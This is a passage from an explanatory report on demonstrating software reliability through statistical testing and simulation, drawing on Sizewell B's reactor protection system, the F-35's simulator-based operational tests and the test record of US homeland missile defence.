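Littlewood shows the same pattern in a command and control system. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 seconds of testing, a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, at 74,364 seconds, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. Testing time had increased nearly 12-fold, but the average time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. This is probably because testing finds frequent faults early, so later corrections remove rarer faults, which take longer to find and affect reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in some 5,000 years of running.

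Most growth models also assume that every correction works, which is a weakness even for modest claims. But a correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood notes that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only good evidence that the latest correction did no harm is a long run without failure afterwards, so the testers have to start counting again from zero. Growth models can still help a manager see whether debugging is making progress.

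### Modest claims are within reach

A missile defence that fails against one attack in 1,000 would be a remarkable achievement, yet that claim is a million times weaker than the one Butler and Finelli showed could not feasibly be established by testing. They also found that rare demands make the task easier if each test is quick. If a system faces ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, their one-in-a-billion target takes 1.14 million years of testing. With one input a day it takes 1.32 years, and with one a month it takes 16 days. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answer also takes time.

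In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues that even rough reliability figures are worth having. Suppose an accident happens if one mechanical part fails, which has a probability of one in 100,000, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. Some analysts give software an absurdly small failure probability, which makes the single part look like the main danger. But if the best claim anyone can justify for the software is one in 100, and the backup is no better, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000, and they become the first thing to improve. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show this.

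Ashmore's team had also built an automatic test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core takes about four hours to run the 4.61 million tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence. With 32 cores and 24 hours, the team could test all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a small program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals. Testing every input removes the need for statistics, but it is impractical for air defence software, because a single track with a position and speed in three dimensions, each stored in 16 bits, has nearly 10²⁹ possible values.

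For weapons, the obstacle is running enough live tests. If a simulated engagement takes five minutes, one test rig can run 2,995 of them in just over ten days, but a programme that managed ten live intercepts a year would need about 300 years to run as many.

### Sizewell B

The best-documented attempt to put these ideas into practice is at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Its computerised primary protection system shuts the reactor down when it detects signs of trouble. Like missile defence software, it spends nearly all its time on standby. It runs about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. According to The Independent, the British Computer Society objected that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable.

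The station's original requirement for the primary system was a failure probability of one in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed the evidence could support only one in 1,000, and that a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found this good enough. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, a primary system that met the weaker figure would fail about once in a thousand years, and the backup would still be there. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the target for both systems together as one in 10 million, typically reached by multiplying one in 1,000 for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the backup. Multiplying is valid only if the two systems fail independently, and the argument that they do relied on the backup being simple hardware.

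*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992, using a test rig from a Rolls-Royce company. Littlewood says that the tests in the safety case were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a reliability figure directly from them. The experts combined the test results with an analysis of the code and evidence about how the developers had worked. Statistical testing came after the regulator had licensed the system.

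Published accounts disagree about the size of that statistical test. Bishop and Povyakalo give 5,000 simulated demands, to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. This is consistent with the rule, which requires 4,603. Littlewood appears to put the number at 46,000, enough to support one in 10,000. The smaller number fits the claim the station finally made. Bishop and Povyakalo's later paper, *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (2022), adds that the tests ran on only one of the system's four divisions, which vote on whether to shut down the reactor.

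ONR now treats one in 10,000 as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. It highly recommends statistical testing but expects the case for the software to rest mainly on how well engineers have built and analysed it. For a later reactor design, ONR's *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* records a proposal for 5,000 tests on the real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator.

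Shutdown software suits this method unusually well. Engineers can list the events that call for a shutdown, such as a failed pump or a loss of coolant, and estimate how often each occurs. The software returns to the same starting state after each shutdown, and a pass is easy to recognise because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. Air defence software is harder to test this way because an enemy chooses the events, the software carries over tracks from earlier in the battle, and the correct response is sometimes to hold fire.

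### What has to be true for the count to mean anything

The arithmetic is simple, and Ladkin and Littlewood have heard of many developers who want to "put in the numbers" and read off a reliability level. They say that this generally won't work, because the conditions for it do not hold. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Sizewell B, includes much the same conditions in its own description of statistical testing. There are four main ones:

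- The tests are independent. Software given exactly the same inputs from the same starting state does the same thing, so repeating a test adds nothing. If 3,000 runs consist of ten scenarios played 300 times each, the testers have ten tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 0.1%.
- The tests follow the real operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs and the real ones have identical distributions, because a single rare input can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its job. Past records may never include that combination.
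- The software, its settings and its equipment stay the same. Surroundings count as well. In one assessment, the developers were sure that their software did not depend on GPS, until the assessors switched on a GPS jammer and it soon stopped working properly.
- The testers recognise every failure. If their checks catch only half of the failures, a bound of 0.1% is really 0.2%.

For weapons, the operational profile is the hardest part of the claim to get right. Suppose that 1% of test attacks involve jamming, as in the earlier invented example. Then about 30 of 2,995 tests include jamming. If the software passes every test, the bound is 0.1% for the whole mix but 9.5% for jamming alone. If an enemy jams in every attack, the 9.5% bound is the one that applies.

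Ashmore suggests a partial remedy, which is to test against several different distributions. Testers can go further and run a full series of tests for each kind of attack. The overall failure probability is an average over the kinds, so if the probability is below one in 1,000 for every kind, the average is too, however the enemy mixes them. Twenty kinds would take about 60,000 tests, which is feasible in simulation. This protects against unexpected mixtures of known attacks, but not against a kind of attack the testers didn't include.

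### What an update does to earlier tests

Strictly, an update creates a new program that has not been tested. Littlewood recommends treating safety-critical software this way after a correction. The same reasoning applies to new features and to changes in settings that affect what the software does, such as the stored rules an air defence system uses to identify aircraft.

This seems extreme for a small change, and engineers often have good reason to think an update left the critical parts alone. They can then carry over some of the earlier evidence, but how much depends on a separate analysis of the change, not on the test count. Suppose an assessor was 95% sure that the old version met its claim, is 90% sure that the update did no harm, and can't vouch for the new version if it did. The assessor can then be only about 86% sure that the new version meets the claim until it has passed tests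 of its own. Five such updates without new tests would lower the assessor's confidence to about 56%.

Earlier tests can also lose value while the software stays the same, for example when an enemy fields a new type of missile.

A military cannot run thousands of live tests even once, let alone repeat them for software it updates several times a year. It can run thousands of simulated tests after each update. But 2,995 passes in a simulator support a reliability figure for simulated attacks, which applies to real attacks only as far as the simulation matches them.

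## Building a simulation and checking it against reality

No simulation matches reality in every respect, so each is validated for one stated purpose at a time. A simulation that gets the weather wrong may still be accurate about how long a computer takes to plan a shot. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), in force since 17 September 2024, sets validation rules for every simulation that supports the department's decisions. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) followed on 9 December and covers simulations whose results replace live data in operational and live-fire tests. It lists the missile defence system as an example.

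### From intended use to accreditation

The requirements in the two documents can be arranged as eight steps, in the order they would be carried out. The example is an invented air defence battery whose software must work out a shot within ten seconds of detecting a missile.

1. State the intended use. The statement says what problem the users want to solve, how they will run the simulation and what kind of output they will take from it. Here they want to estimate how often the software takes longer than ten seconds against one to four short-range ballistic missiles, without jamming.
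2. List what to model. The battery's radar and computers belong on the list, and so do the incoming missiles, the terrain, the weather and the crew. The plan must also name anything it leaves out or holds fixed that could change the result.
3. Set the acceptable error. The manual puts this at the beginning, before anyone has seen a comparison. Testers who set the limit afterwards can choose one that the simulation happens to meet.
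4. Verify the code. Programmers check, for example, that a simulated missile follows the intended equations.
5. Collect live data. The data can come from contractors' tests, military tests, exercises or combat, but the live conditions have to match the simulated ones. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the simulation or from the conditions.
6. Compare the two sets of results and estimate the remaining uncertainty.
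7. Record the limits. The record includes the version, the sources and dates of the data, the assumptions and the conditions under which the simulation is not valid.
8. Accredit. Only after this decision do testers make the "runs for record", whose results count, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

Different bodies answer for different parts of this work.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is the simulation acceptable for an operational test? | The operational test agency |
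| Is it acceptable for a live-fire test, which measures the damage that weapons do? | The organisation responsible for live-fire testing |
| Does it represent foreign weapons and forces accurately? | The Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Does a widely shared model represent American forces accurately? | The head of the service or agency they belong to |

The agency that plans to use a simulation also accredits it, so DOT&E's review is useful. DOT&E does not accredit simulations, but for the programmes it oversees, it approves the overall plan for using them, reviews the detailed plans for checking them and analyses the results itself.

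The Defense Intelligence Agency has the hardest job in the table. If the United States has never measured a foreign missile in flight, the agency can compare the simulated missile only with intelligence about the real one. If that intelligence is wrong, the simulation can be wrong even when all eight steps were done correctly.

### Choosing the live tests

Testers checking a simulation deliberately choose conditions that are spread out, because they want to find where the simulation goes wrong, including under rare conditions. This differs from estimating a failure probability, for which they draw demands at random from the operational profile.

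The Department of Defense's manual recommends space-filling designs for this. If range, speed and altitude each have five levels, there are 125 combinations. Five well-chosen tests can include every level of every condition once. The other 120 combinations remain untested, so an error that appears only at long range, low altitude and high speed together may go undetected. But these five tests cover the conditions much better than five tests at medium range.

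The manual also requires testers to justify the number of tests, for instance with a power analysis, which calculates how many they need to detect an error of a given size. Suppose the battery's planning times have a standard deviation of one second, and the simulation has run so often that its average is certain. The testers reject the simulation if the gap between the live and simulated averages is so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. They need 8 live tests for an 80% chance of detecting a one-second error in the simulated average, 32 for a half-second error, and 126 for a quarter-second error.

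With only four live tests, a simulation that is wrong by a full second passes almost half the time. Perversely, this way of testing makes it easier for a bad simulation to pass when there is less live data. A better rule requires the testers to show that the error is within the limit. After 16 tests, the 95% confidence interval around the live average extends 0.49 seconds either way. With fewer than 16, they could not show that even a perfect simulation was accurate to within half a second.

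### The right average and the wrong failures

A simulation can match the real software's average and still miss the failures that matter. Suppose the simulation of the battery gives planning times that are normally distributed with an average of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. The real software averages 5.7 seconds in 95% of engagements. In the other 5%, two missiles' tracks cross, the software has to sort them out again, and it averages 11.7 seconds. The standard deviation is 1 second within each group. The real software's overall average is 0.95 × 5.7 + 0.05 × 11.7 = 6 seconds, the same as the simulation's.

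| | Simulation | Real software |
|---|---|---|
| Average planning time | 6.0 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Half of all times are below | 6.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Share of times over the ten-second limit | 0.003% | 4.8% |

The simulation predicts about one late shot in 30,000, but the real battery is late about once in 21 shots. The engineers might notice that the real times vary more and widen the simulated distribution until its standard deviation also matches. The simulation would then predict about one late shot in 125, which is still only about a sixth of the real rate.

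Twenty live tests drawn at random might not reveal the problem. There is a 36% chance that none of them includes crossing tracks. In that case, the live average would probably be about 5.7 seconds, close enough to 6 that the difference would look like chance.

Comparing whole distributions is better than comparing averages, but it doesn't always help here. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, compares the shares of simulated and real results that fall below each possible time and finds the largest gap between them. With 20 live tests, a gap is significant only if it exceeds about 29 percentage points. The largest gap in this example is about 9 points, and it lies in the middle of the distribution, among shots that arrive in good time.

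So the testers have to compare the extremes directly, using the share of times over ten seconds. They would need 59 random tests for a 95% chance of including at least one case of crossing tracks. If they suspect that crossing tracks cause trouble, they can stage a case deliberately. A single result near 11.7 seconds would be nearly six standard deviations from the simulation's prediction of 6 seconds. One deliberate test can therefore be more useful than dozens of random ones, provided somebody has thought of the right condition to test.

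### Tuning, checking and uncertainty

Engineers usually adjust a simulation until it reproduces the live results they already have. This is acceptable, but the match is not evidence that the simulation is right. A simulation with enough adjustable settings can match ten live tests perfectly and be badly wrong about the eleventh. The Department of Defense's manual therefore forbids validating a simulation with the data used to "create, fit, or train it".

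Testers can check a simulation against results they held back from tuning, or they can write down its prediction before each new live test. The manual prescribes the second approach, in a cycle where engineers predict, test and then refine. Once they have used a result to refine the simulation, it can no longer serve as a check, which is a problem when live tests are scarce. A programme with ten intercepts that holds back four has only six for tuning, and four are too few to catch even fairly large errors.

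The manual divides the uncertainty that remains after the comparison into two kinds. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks with more runs. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error that nobody has identified, so more runs don't reduce it. Suppose a defence succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated attacks. The margin of error from chance is only about 0.4 percentage points. But if nobody knows how strongly the enemy's missile reflects radar, and the lowest and highest plausible values give success rates of 80% and 98%, reporting "95%, plus or minus 0.4" would be badly misleading, because the simulation supports the whole range from 80% to 98%. Statisticians use the term "model discrepancy" for the difference between what a simulation predicts and what would really happen.

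For conditions with no live data, the manual allows weaker checks, such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed simulation, or extrapolation from physical laws. Comparing two simulations is of little use if both contain the same guess about the enemy. Engineers can also break the simulation into parts, check each part in a laboratory or a smaller test, and then check the connections between them. According to the manual, the lack of live data may in some cases rule out accreditation for those conditions.

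### Why the F-35 needed a simulator

The F-35, a stealth fighter that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly, shows how much can depend on these steps. Its operational tests included 89 live missions and 64 trials in a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. The test ranges could not supply the enemies the aircraft was designed to fight. DOT&E (2024) reports that in the ten valid live trials of defence against manned aircraft, American fighters such as F-16s and F/A-18s played the attackers. Only one trial included fifth-generation opponents, the stealthy class that includes the F-35. DOT&E concluded that these trials could evaluate the F-35 only against older types of aircraft.

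The live missions also depended on simulations. Pilots cannot fire real missiles at each other, so computers on the range calculated each missile's flight and which aircraft it hit. Another program put artificial missile warnings on the F-35 pilots' displays. It tracked the missiles perfectly, and it could produce a radar track even when the pilot had the radar on standby. DOT&E thought the warnings were very probably much better than pilots would get in combat, which sometimes biased results in the F-35's favour. Nobody could measure by how much, because safety rules prevent the necessary tests against live missiles.

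In the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River, Maryland, F-35 pilots sit in cockpits with the same control layout as the aircraft, inside domes that display the view outside the cockpit. Other pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar domes. Computers simulate the missiles, ground defences and surroundings. Using real pilots avoids the need to model their decisions, although some of the F-35 pilots worked for contractors and were not from combat units.

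Each simulated aircraft is an "F-35-in-a-box", a model that runs a version of the aircraft's own mission software. Trials can therefore reveal faults in that software that an imitation might not reproduce. But the software receives its data from modelled sensors, and according to DOT&E, the sensor models are not detailed enough to predict how the radar and other equipment perform once installed in an aircraft.

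Moving software to different computers can also change how it behaves. When the F-35 programme transferred existing functions to new computers in the aircraft, the software did not work satisfactorily, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2024, and the services refused to accept the new aircraft for about a year. A program that runs well in a simulator may likewise have faults that appear only on the aircraft's own hardware.

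### Six years late

After an earlier simulation facility failed, as described in POGO's *The F-35*, the programme aimed to have the Joint Simulation Environment ready in 2017. In its account of 2019, DOT&E said that the project had fallen significantly behind schedule. By the end of September 2020 the live missions were over, and DOT&E listed the 64 simulator trials and two missile firings as the only required events left. A year later the trials still had no official date because verification and validation were holding them up, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2021. DOT&E's article for the following year gave the date as the end of August 2023 and called it at risk.

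An executive committee for the F-35 accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 known deficiencies, which DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2023 places in the F-35 model, the simulated battlefield and the models of other friendly and enemy forces. DOT&E examined the measures for working around them, judged that the trials would be adequate and approved them on 8 September. Pilots finished all 64 that month:

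- 31 combined missions, in which some F-35s fought enemy aircraft and air defences while others attacked targets on the ground
- 22 defences against cruise missiles, with between 4 and 22 missiles in each attack
- 11 defences against manned aircraft

The end of the process looks rushed. The verification and validation report that DOT&E cites is dated 7 September, six days after the accreditation that should have been based on it. The team may have finished the checks before it finished the report. DOT&E had also agreed in August that practice trials could count towards the score if later analysis and validation supported them. The manual that took effect 15 months later requires verification and validation to be complete before accreditation.

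### How far the simulated missions can be trusted

DOT&E judged the simulator's mission results more credible than those from the ranges, mainly because the simulated threats were more realistic. It also said that the simulator trials would not have been credible without the live flights, which provided data for checking the models of the F-35's sensors and other systems. The flights measured how the equipment performed, and the simulator used those measurements to estimate what would happen in a large battle against modern weapons. There was no real battle of that kind to compare with the simulated ones, so confidence in them rests largely on checks of their parts.

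The accreditation covered a "relatively narrow range of threats and operational conditions", and DOT&E warned against drawing conclusions from the results about more advanced threats or harder conditions.

The cruise missile trials, which made up about a third of the programme (22 of 64 trials), had a more serious problem. DOT&E rated their limitations as significant and said they effectively prevented testers from assessing the F-35's performance from start to finish in this role, which was the trials' main purpose. The description of those limitations is blacked out.

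The simulated aircraft also never broke down. On the ranges, maintenance problems prevented 13 of the 20 combined missions from flying with the planned groups of four aircraft of the same model. According to DOT&E, only 30% of the American fleet could perform all assigned missions at a given time in fiscal year 2023. A success rate from the simulator therefore describes what the F-35 can do when enough working aircraft are available.

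### What outsiders can learn from secret results

DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March. The American services had already received more than 600 F-35s by then, so there was little left to decide. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says that the armed services committees of Congress had the report only briefly, and that some members' staff still had not seen any version in October 2024. POGO obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) described it on 21 November.

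Outsiders can learn from that copy how many trials there were, what kinds of mission they covered, who flew them and which software they used. They can also read some of the limitations, and DOT&E's conclusion that the testing as a whole was adequate to evaluate the aircraft.

Outsiders cannot learn what the evaluation found, because the redactions cover how many simulated missions succeeded, how many aircraft each side lost and the overall conclusions. The report leaves the detailed limits of the models to a separate document on the simulator's verification and validation. Without that document, outsiders cannot see how closely the simulator matched the live flights, how much error the testers had agreed to accept or how the 65 deficiencies might have affected the outcome.

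The public record does not show that the weapon performed well in its trials. A test is adequate if it produces enough evidence for a judgement, even an unfavourable one, and officials can approve a weapon for production despite poor results. The number of passes is secret, so outsiders cannot apply the earlier calculation for 64 passes in a row. Even 64 passes would not justify using that calculation, because the trials covered three different kinds of mission under deliberately chosen conditions.

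Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of the conditions under which an F-35 loses would help an enemy, and the Department of Defense's manual requires testers to protect such findings. But the Pentagon has also withheld unclassified material. Inside Defense reported criticism of the Pentagon's decision to keep performance data out of a public annual report by labeling it "controlled unclassified information". POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021 but DOD Testing Office Hiding Full Extent* found that most of the important details about the aircraft appeared only in the non-public version.

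POGO proposes that DOT&E publish its overall conclusions on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is ready for combat, while the supporting evidence stays classified. Outsiders would at least know the conclusions, though they could not check them.

### Keeping the simulator up to date

An accreditation applies to one version of a simulation, and the F-35's software keeps changing. The trials of September 2023 used version 30R02, which the test aircraft had carried when formal testing began in December 2018. By 2023 the fleet had moved to 30R07. DOT&E accepted the older version because later ones had added few new capabilities. But according to an annex to the same report, later updates often made functions from earlier versions unstable. Having few new capabilities is therefore weak evidence that the newer software would have performed as well.

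The next version in the simulator corresponds to 30R08, which first flew in December 2021. Engineers began integrating it in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited in fiscal year 2026. DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 article, *F-35 Lightning II*, moves accreditation to early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. On that schedule, the simulator would be ready for scored trials about five years after the software's first flight. During fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many about functions that had worked in previous versions.

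DOT&E's main complaint now concerns later versions. Its article says that the programme had contracted for only one more F-35-in-a-box after a release due in 2026, and calls this "unacceptable". DOT&E wants one for every major software release, while the programme office plans to order more as its modernisation plan becomes clearer. At the time of the complaint, the only accredited version of the simulator still represented software that the fleet had replaced years earlier.

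## What simulation leaves out, shown by US homeland missile defence

Suppose the software of an air defence system passes a million simulated attacks without a failure. By the rule for failure-free tests, it fails in at most about three simulated attacks in a million, with 95% confidence. But a real attack may differ from every simulated one in some way that matters. The enemy may have a decoy that nobody modelled, or one that the modellers included but got wrong. Call the probability of such an attack *q* and the bound from simulation *p*. The simulated runs contain no evidence about how the software handles such an attack, so a cautious assessor has to assume that it fails. The overall probability of failure is then at most

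*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*

If *q* is 5%, a million clean runs give a bound of 5.0003%, and nearly all of that comes from *q*.

| Simulated attacks passed, with no failures | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 23.7% |
| 2,995 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

With *q* at 5%, increasing the number of runs from 64 to 2,995 nearly halves the bound, but a further increase to a million lowers the bound by about a tenth of a percentage point.

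The bound is an upper limit, so the actual failure rate may be lower. If the software handles half of the surprises, it fails in about 2.5% of attacks, but no number of simulated runs can show whether it handles half of them, all of them or none.

More runs cannot reduce or measure *q*, because every run tests only what the simulation includes. A simulation that leaves out 1% of real attacks and one that leaves out half can both produce a million passes. Engineers can lower *q* by adding what they had left out, but they have to learn about it from another source, such as intelligence, a live test or a war. Testers can also roughly estimate *q* by counting how often something surprised them in live events.

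### Sources of model discrepancy

In missile defence, simulation and reality can differ in at least six ways:

- Threats and decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels alongside a heavy warhead. A simulated attack contains only the decoys that modellers know about or have guessed.
- Adaptation. An enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it again, so *q* can rise after the simulation is finished.
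- Debris. Rockets shed parts, and a successful intercept produces a cloud of fragments in which the next interceptor has to find the next warhead.
- Raid size. Software that handles one missile easily may run out of time or memory when ten arrive together.
- Links between systems. A radar and a launcher can each work perfectly in their own simulators and fail together because one sends its tracks later than the other expects.
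- Operators. A model may give the crew a fixed reaction time and the right decision. A real crew that has never seen an attack may hesitate or distrust the alarm.

A seventh source is harder to notice because it makes test results look better. The simulation and the software under test can share a wrong assumption, so that one error undermines both the weapon and its test (a common-cause failure). In early tests of the American homeland defence, the software picked out the warhead by comparing each object with reference data on the features that the warhead and decoys were expected to show. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a critical history by an advocacy group, likens this to matching a template. If one intelligence estimate supplies both the reference data and the simulated warhead, the software will recognise the simulated warhead every time, even if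 the estimate is wrong and the real warhead looks quite different.

### The defence of the American homeland

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system is the only deployed system that defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and nobody has ever fired one in combat. According to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a North Korean missile would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 of those minutes, which is when GMD tries to hit it.

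Radars and satellites track the missile. Computers on the ground plan the engagement, assign interceptors and send them corrections in flight. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which uses an infrared sensor to distinguish the warhead from nearby objects and then steers into the warhead. The kill vehicle carries no explosive and destroys the warhead by the force of the collision.

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) attempted 20 intercepts between October 1999 and December 2023. The first ten used prototypes, and five hit. The other ten, from 2006 onwards, used production interceptors, and seven hit by the agency's own scoring. In the most recent attempt on the public record, on 11 December 2023, an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range target, according to the MDA's *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023).

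One of the 12 hits, from a test in September 2006, is disputed. The MDA's director called the test "a total success", but in 2012 the head of DOT&E told Congress that the kill vehicle had struck only a glancing blow, which would not have destroyed the warhead. The MDA still counts the test as a success, partly because an intercept was not its primary objective. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts it as a failure, which seems the better choice for judging whether the system stops warheads.

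Two other published figures can mislead. American Machinist's *US missile defense reports successful missile intercept* (2023) calls the latest hit GMD's 13th, which fits the official record if the two interceptors fired at one target in 2019 count as separate hits. A Missile Defense Agency fact sheet gives 92 successes in 112 attempts, or 82%, but that total combines GMD with Aegis, THAAD and Patriot, which mostly face slower missiles and have done better in tests.

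The table gives the range of hit probabilities compatible with GMD's own record.

| Tests counted | Hits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, by the agency's scoring | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| All, with the glancing blow as a miss | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% |
| Production interceptors only, by the agency's scoring | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Since June 2014 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |

These intervals rest on three false assumptions: that the tests were alike, independent and typical of a real attack. Engineers changed the interceptor after failures, so the older results come from equipment that no longer exists. The last row looks best partly because it begins just after the last failure, which inflates the success rate.

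The military would fire several interceptors at each missile. Suppose it fires four, each with a 60% chance of hitting, and that misses are independent. The chance that at least one hits is then 97%. Firing at ten missiles would use 40 of the 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all ten would be 77%. Replacing 60% with the ends of the first interval changes that chance to 16% or 99%. So even on generous assumptions, 20 tests are too few to show whether the system would probably stop such an attack. Misses are not independent if one decoy fools all four kill vehicles, and in that case firing four is no better than firing one.

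### What the flight tests found

In the eight official failures, a cooling system broke down, three kill vehicles did not separate from their boosters, two interceptors never left the ground, a thruster failed and a guidance unit malfunctioned. None happened because the software chose the wrong object. Only one is recorded as a software fault, a design error in a diagnostic check that stopped an interceptor from launching in December 2004.

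The rest of the software could still be faulty. In several of the failures, the kill vehicle never got far enough to look for the warhead. In a July 2001 test, the kill vehicle hit the target, but the radar at the test site reported a miss. In a battle, that error could waste interceptors on a warhead already destroyed.

Two failures in January 2010 show how live tests find what simulations leave out. The target's rocket expelled unburned fuel around the end of its burn, which made the scene more complex than anyone had expected, and the main tracking radar shut down. The kill vehicle had reportedly found the warhead already, but it missed because workers had left out a small locking wire during manufacture. A simulation built from the design drawings would not have included the unburned fuel or the wire's omission.

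In December, the kill vehicle's thrusters shook its guidance unit so fast that the unit gave false readings. Signs of this had appeared in flight tests since 2001, but engineers had blamed electromagnetic interference. Existing ground equipment could not detect or reproduce vibrations at such high frequencies, so Boeing built a new test rig. By then the MDA had put ten of these interceptors into silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a GAO estimate that showing the type could hit a target and repairing the interceptors already built cost at least $1.98 billion.

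Two surprises in ten tests of production interceptors would put *q* at roughly 20%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 56%. Engineers have since dealt with the vibration, which lowers *q*, but a real enemy would raise it by trying to cause surprises, which nobody did in these tests. The estimate is crude, but it is still better evidence about *q* than any number of simulated runs.

### What the testers arranged in advance

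Most of the hits took place under conditions that made the kill vehicle's task easier:

- In every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The only night test, in 2002, failed before the kill vehicle could look for anything.
- Only two tests have used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. Shorter-range targets fly more slowly.
- When tests included decoys, these were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In the first test, in 1999, the kill vehicle found a large balloon before it found the warhead, and DOT&E was unsure whether it would have hit without the balloon.
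- The MDA has fired two interceptors at one target only once, and it has never tried to stop several missiles at the same time.

The MDA has kept details of its targets secret since 2002, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder the later tests were. TWZ's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* reports that the December 2023 target carried countermeasures, but nobody has said what they were. When a senator asked in 2013 whether the system had ever faced a tumbling warhead, which varies in brightness as it turns, the agency's director offered to answer in a classified setting. According to the American Physical Society, no test as of 2021 had included what the MDA and DOT&E call complex countermeasures.

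Starting with simple tests is sensible, but there have been few tests of any kind. In 2001 the agency planned 20 intercept tests over five years. By the end of 2006 it had carried out seven, and in two of those the interceptor never left the ground. By comparison, the Navy test-fires its Trident missile about five times a year. The MDA's director argued in 2012 that more than one GMD test a year would leave too little time for analysis, and the head of DOT&E broadly agreed, since each test produced over a terabyte of data. The American Physical Society adds that the MDA has little incentive to make the tests harder, because they are the most visible sign of whether the system works and the MDA regards successes as a message to adversaries.

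Each test costs $200 million to $300 million. To support a claim that the system fails in fewer than one engagement in ten, testers would need 29 tests without a failure. At GMD's average pace, these would take about 36 years and cost at least $5.8 billion, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

### How ground tests and simulations extend the record

The MDA says in its fact sheet that it uses flight tests to "anchor" its simulations. Range safety restrictions prevent a full test along the path a North Korean missile would take, so the MDA has to simulate that case.

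Ground tests can find faults. In February 2025 the MDA ran a hardware-in-the-loop test of homeland defence to check changes it had made after problems in an earlier test. A trial run before its latest series of ground tests exposed many faults in the connections between systems. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a live target resembling an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated the intercept. That was a fair test of the radar and the links, but not of the kill vehicle. The agency also practised tracking on two Air Force missile test launches that year, but it did not attempt a live GMD intercept.

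How much these tests add to the record depends on the models. The American Physical Society, drawing on a 2018 GAO audit, says GMD's assessments routinely used optimistic models of the system and simple models of its surroundings. The MDA had built its threat models itself, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. In 2021 DOT&E still judged the simulations insufficient to estimate the system's effectiveness. Some of this has improved since, but DOT&E repeated much of the criticism in its latest assessment.

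### DOT&E's assessment for fiscal year 2025

DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* concludes that GMD "has demonstrated the capability" to defend the homeland against "a small number" of ballistic missiles with ranges over 3,000 kilometres and "simple countermeasures", provided the full network of sensors is supporting the system.

This statement gives no probability of success, and "demonstrated" can mean that something has happened in tests without meaning that it would usually happen. A reader could easily mistake it for a claim that the system works. It doesn't specify how many missiles count as a small number, or cover an attack that begins by destroying a radar or one with good decoys. The American Physical Society quotes the same wording from a 2024 DOT&E report, so the 2025 tests had not changed DOT&E's conclusion. DOT&E planned to give more detail in a classified assessment in February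 2026.

DOT&E lists five main challenges for American missile defence as a whole, the same five as the year before:

1. Flight and ground tests need realistic versions of current and emerging threats.
2. The linked simulations need to be adequate and accredited, with documented limits.
3. The system has to withstand cyber-attack.
4. Its parts have to exchange data reliably and coordinate their shots.
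5. Test ranges and their instruments need upgrading.

The first two directly concern *q*. When enemies develop missiles faster than the MDA builds targets and threat models, the share of real attacks that lie outside the simulation grows even if the software stays the same. DOT&E suggests targets with adjustable features, so that testers can quickly explore many variations on a threat. This is a good way to cover uncertainty about a known missile, but it cannot cover a feature that nobody thought to make adjustable.

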